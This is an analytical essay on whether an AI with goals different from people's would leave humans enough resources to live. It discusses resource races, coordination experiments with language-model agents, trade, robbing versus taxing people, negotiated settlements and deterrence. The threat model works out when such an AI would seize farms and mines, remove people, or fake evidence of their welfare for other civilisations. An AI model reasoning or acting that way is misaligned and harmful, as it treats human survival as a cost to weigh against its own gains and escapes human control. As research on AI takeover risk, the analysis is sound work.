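At Binder's growth rate, a lead of a few days matters very little unless a slightly larger AI can destroy a slightly smaller one. Christiano's claim therefore holds only if growth is much faster or a small advantage can decide a war. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage early.

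The forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes a similar argument about building solar collectors around the Sun. It calculates that a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. A commenter agreed that a gap of even one year would be decisive, and concluded that no group with the technology would let such a gap open.

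An AI loses far more by sparing people if it is in a race. In the earlier example, an AI that left people 5 percent of its starting industry was delayed by about a month, which would lose a patient AI one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. Against an otherwise equal rival that left people nothing, it would start 5 percent smaller and stay that way. If the two later divided everything according to size, it would get 48.7 percent instead of 50, losing 2.6 percent of its share. That is about 1.5 billion times the loss from the month's delay alone, and a slight preference for human survival would not be nearly enough to make the AI accept it.

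The race could continue beyond the solar system. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who keep any unoccupied star they reach first, because nobody can enforce a claim from a distance. The fastest travelers on average come to dominate the frontier, since slower colonists find the stars already taken. AIs that paused for the sake of others would become rare there. Hanson also concludes that such colonists would probably not leave the solar system until economic growth here had slowed, so they would build a great deal near people first. *Space races* questions how much of the available resources such a race would consume, because if ships travel very long distances between stops, there are few generations in which competition can select for speed.

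### What coordination would change

If rival AIs could agree on shares, none would have to hurry, and each could treat a deposit as a sole owner would. They could also agree to each leave people the same amount, so that none fell behind. Such agreements would be useful only if the AIs could enforce them. Advanced AIs might do this by inspecting one another's code or by jointly building another AI they all trusted, although inspection might reveal an AI's weaknesses to its rivals.

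Today's AIs often fail to coordinate even when it would benefit them. In an experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a language model shared an energy reserve that refilled faster or slower depending on how much was left. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running, and they could not communicate. They preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful, but when demand was 20 percent above the reserve's maximum refill rate, it took them only five to seven rounds to drain it below the level at which it refilled fastest. A calculation showed that even purely selfish users would have preserved it if they had cared enough about later rounds.

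Communication helps agents share resources, but not always enough. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave AI agents a shared computing budget, with each agent working for a different researcher. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when they had a leader told to put the most valuable work first.

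Agreeing on rules can be harder than inventing them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a simulated fishery by writing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. When the fish could not support everyone, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but rejected those laws in a vote.

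These experiments are fairly good evidence about AI agents in 2026, but an AI able to take over the world would presumably be better at making agreements. That would not always help people, because AIs could agree to divide up the farms rather than leave them alone.

### Why trade does not guarantee a living

People might protect themselves by having something to sell. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania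 works 45.

The theory assumes that the people of Sylvania go on existing. It shows that their work has some value, but not that it is worth more than the land and food that keep them alive. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than they could have by trading with them.

Whether people could earn a living would depend on the price of robots and land. If a robot costs $1 an hour, a person who works 2,000 hours a year can earn about $2,000. If land rents for $3,000 a hectare, which solar companies could pay in the earlier example, the tenth of a hectare needed to grow a plain diet costs about $300 a year, so that person could probably survive. If robots later cost 5 cents an hour and land rents for $30,000 a hectare, the same work earns $100 and the land costs $3,000. The person would then starve, despite still having a comparative advantage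 in some kind of work.

Trade with a powerful AI could also be worth little to people. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people and weaker AIs stop using the products of a much more powerful AI and so get no economic benefit from it. That would not matter to people who could support themselves, but they would need to keep their land to do so.

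### Robbing people or taxing them

An AI strong enough to rob people might still prefer to leave them productive. In Thompson's first case, the zinc example, the AI buys because people can punish theft. The other cases remove people's protections one at a time.

Even if people cannot punish the AI, it has a reason to take only part of what they produce, because people who lose everything have no incentive to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson used the same argument to explain why a settled dictator may collect taxes while a passing bandit takes everything. If people can move to a rival's territory, the AI has another reason to limit what it takes.

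The condition is the same in both cases. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets every year by taking only part. If a gain next year counts for *δ* times as much as a gain now, the AI holds back when

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

For example, robbing people might bring in 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while taxing them brings in 40 a year. The AI taxes them if it values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a digital AI to meet this condition easily because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

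But even a long-lived AI may rob people if it can reinvest what it steals. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, a unit next year is worth only 55 percent of a unit now, so taxing people is worth about 90 in total and robbing them about 112. Even an AI with no impatience would rob them, because the stolen zinc would help it build more machines. Thompson's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI whose growth has slowed than for one that is growing fast.

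The argument fails once the AI can run the mines without people. Suppose it can seize a mine and use robots to get 60 a year from it, after paying for the robots. Taking the mine is then better this year and every year after, because the AI would collect only 40 in tax. The formula would require *δ* to be at least 1.5, which is impossible however patient the AI is.

Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better uses for its time, such as interstellar engineering, and could leave the mining to people. This is unconvincing because the superintelligence wouldn't have to do the mining itself if cheap robots with just enough intelligence to mine zinc could replace human miners.

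In the last of Thompson's cases, the AI has only one chance to take from people. People could respond by producing just enough for themselves and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. Paying makes sense if the later delivery is worth more to the AI than what it could get by ignoring people. If their zinc is worth 50 to the AI and its next-best option is worth 45, the delivery must keep at least 90 percent of its value after discounting. The strategy also assumes that people can act together to withhold zinc and that the AI can't take the mine.

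Thompson's model best fits the first years of automation, when AIs would still need human workers. That need would help protect people's power stations and fuel when they would be most valuable to an AI, but the protection would end as robots took over the remaining jobs.

AIs don't always follow the incentives in such a model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four AI agents shared a pool of money that doubled after each round, up to a limit. In one version, an agent called the king chose last and could take everything that was left. Across the six models Borah compared in detail, the pool lasted all 12 rounds 77 percent less often, on average, than in games between equals. Only GPT-4o and o3 ever kept it going to the end.

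In two of those successful games, the king took little at first and a large share in the final round, much as a patient ruler would if he knew the end was coming. The other kings often ruined themselves along with their subjects. These models are older and played only five games in each version, so the results are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. They do show that an AI can understand a simple game and still destroy something it would profit from preserving.

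### How much people could demand

Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize argues that an AI with different goals would probably negotiate with humans instead of fighting them. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some settlement. Rational parties mostly fight when they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises, or want something they cannot divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AIs, although he gives misaligned AI about a 5 percent chance of directly causing human extinction if transformative AI arrives this century.

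Even if he is right that a settlement is likely, it might be a poor one for people. An AI has no selfish reason to give them more than *F*, the amount it would lose by overcoming them by force.

Suppose today's economy produces 100 units a year, keeping everyone alive takes 10 of them, and removing people would cost the AI 30 once. If the AI can earn 59 percent a year on its capital, promising people 10 a year forever costs it about 17 today, so it prefers to settle. People could demand nearly 18 a year before removing them became the cheaper option. If removing them cost only 10, the AI would refuse to pay even the 10 a year they need to survive.

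The settlement becomes less secure when growth slows and the AI discounts the future less. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the same 10 a year has a present value of 1,000, far more than the 30 needed to remove people. The AI would by then be so rich that 1,000 was trivial, but an AI indifferent to people would still save it. The AI's growing strength would also tend to reduce *F*, so an agreement that suited both sides in the first year might not suit the AI in the tenth. Barnett's view that promises would not be a serious problem is therefore the weakest part of his case.

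People could try to deter the AI from removing them by threatening to destroy power stations, refineries and chip plants. A device that did this automatically if they died might also make the AI keep any promise it had made to them. The threatened damage would have to outweigh what the AI could gain by taking everything people needed, which would be difficult to achieve once the AI had built factories in many places. Building the device would also give the AI a reason to disarm people before they finished. People might also fail to act together, since one government could accept terms that another refused.

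### Sparing people for the sake of other civilisations

An AI might have reasons to keep humans alive other than their work or land. It could one day meet other civilisations, or AIs they had built, which might be more willing to trust an AI that had not killed its creators. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation designed to test its behaviour. Either possibility would make people slightly more valuable alive, so the AI would move their farms and power stations later in its order of extraction.

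Suppose a perfectly patient AI could lose 1 percent of everything it would ever have because another civilisation disapproved of what it had done. Even a one in 600 million chance of that loss would be enough to justify a month's delay to keep people alive.

The weight an AI gave to the idea could also depend on how it made decisions. An AI that considered only the effects of its actions would spare people only if it expected someone to find out and respond. It might spare them even without that expectation if it thought other AIs reasoned as it did, because its own choice would then be evidence about how they treated their creators and might treat it. Christiano thinks arguments of this kind, and the rewards surviving humans might offer, could be enough to make an AI care about people a tiny bit. Soares is sceptical of the reasoning about distant AIs but finds it plausible that an AI would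 record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens.

Keeping a recording of humans, or a small reserve of a few thousand people, would not stop the AI from taking everyone else's farms. Other civilisations might be as satisfied with the reserve as with a living population of 8 billion. If they could not check how people were doing, the AI might fake the evidence. They might also not care about humans, or might regard them as a danger.

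An expanding alien civilisation might not reach us for hundreds of millions of years. Even at a discount rate of 0.001 percent a year, a loss 100 million years away counts for practically nothing today. The prospect of meeting aliens could therefore influence an AI that was almost perfectly patient and had no urgent rivals, but it would hardly restrain one racing to secure its first power stations.
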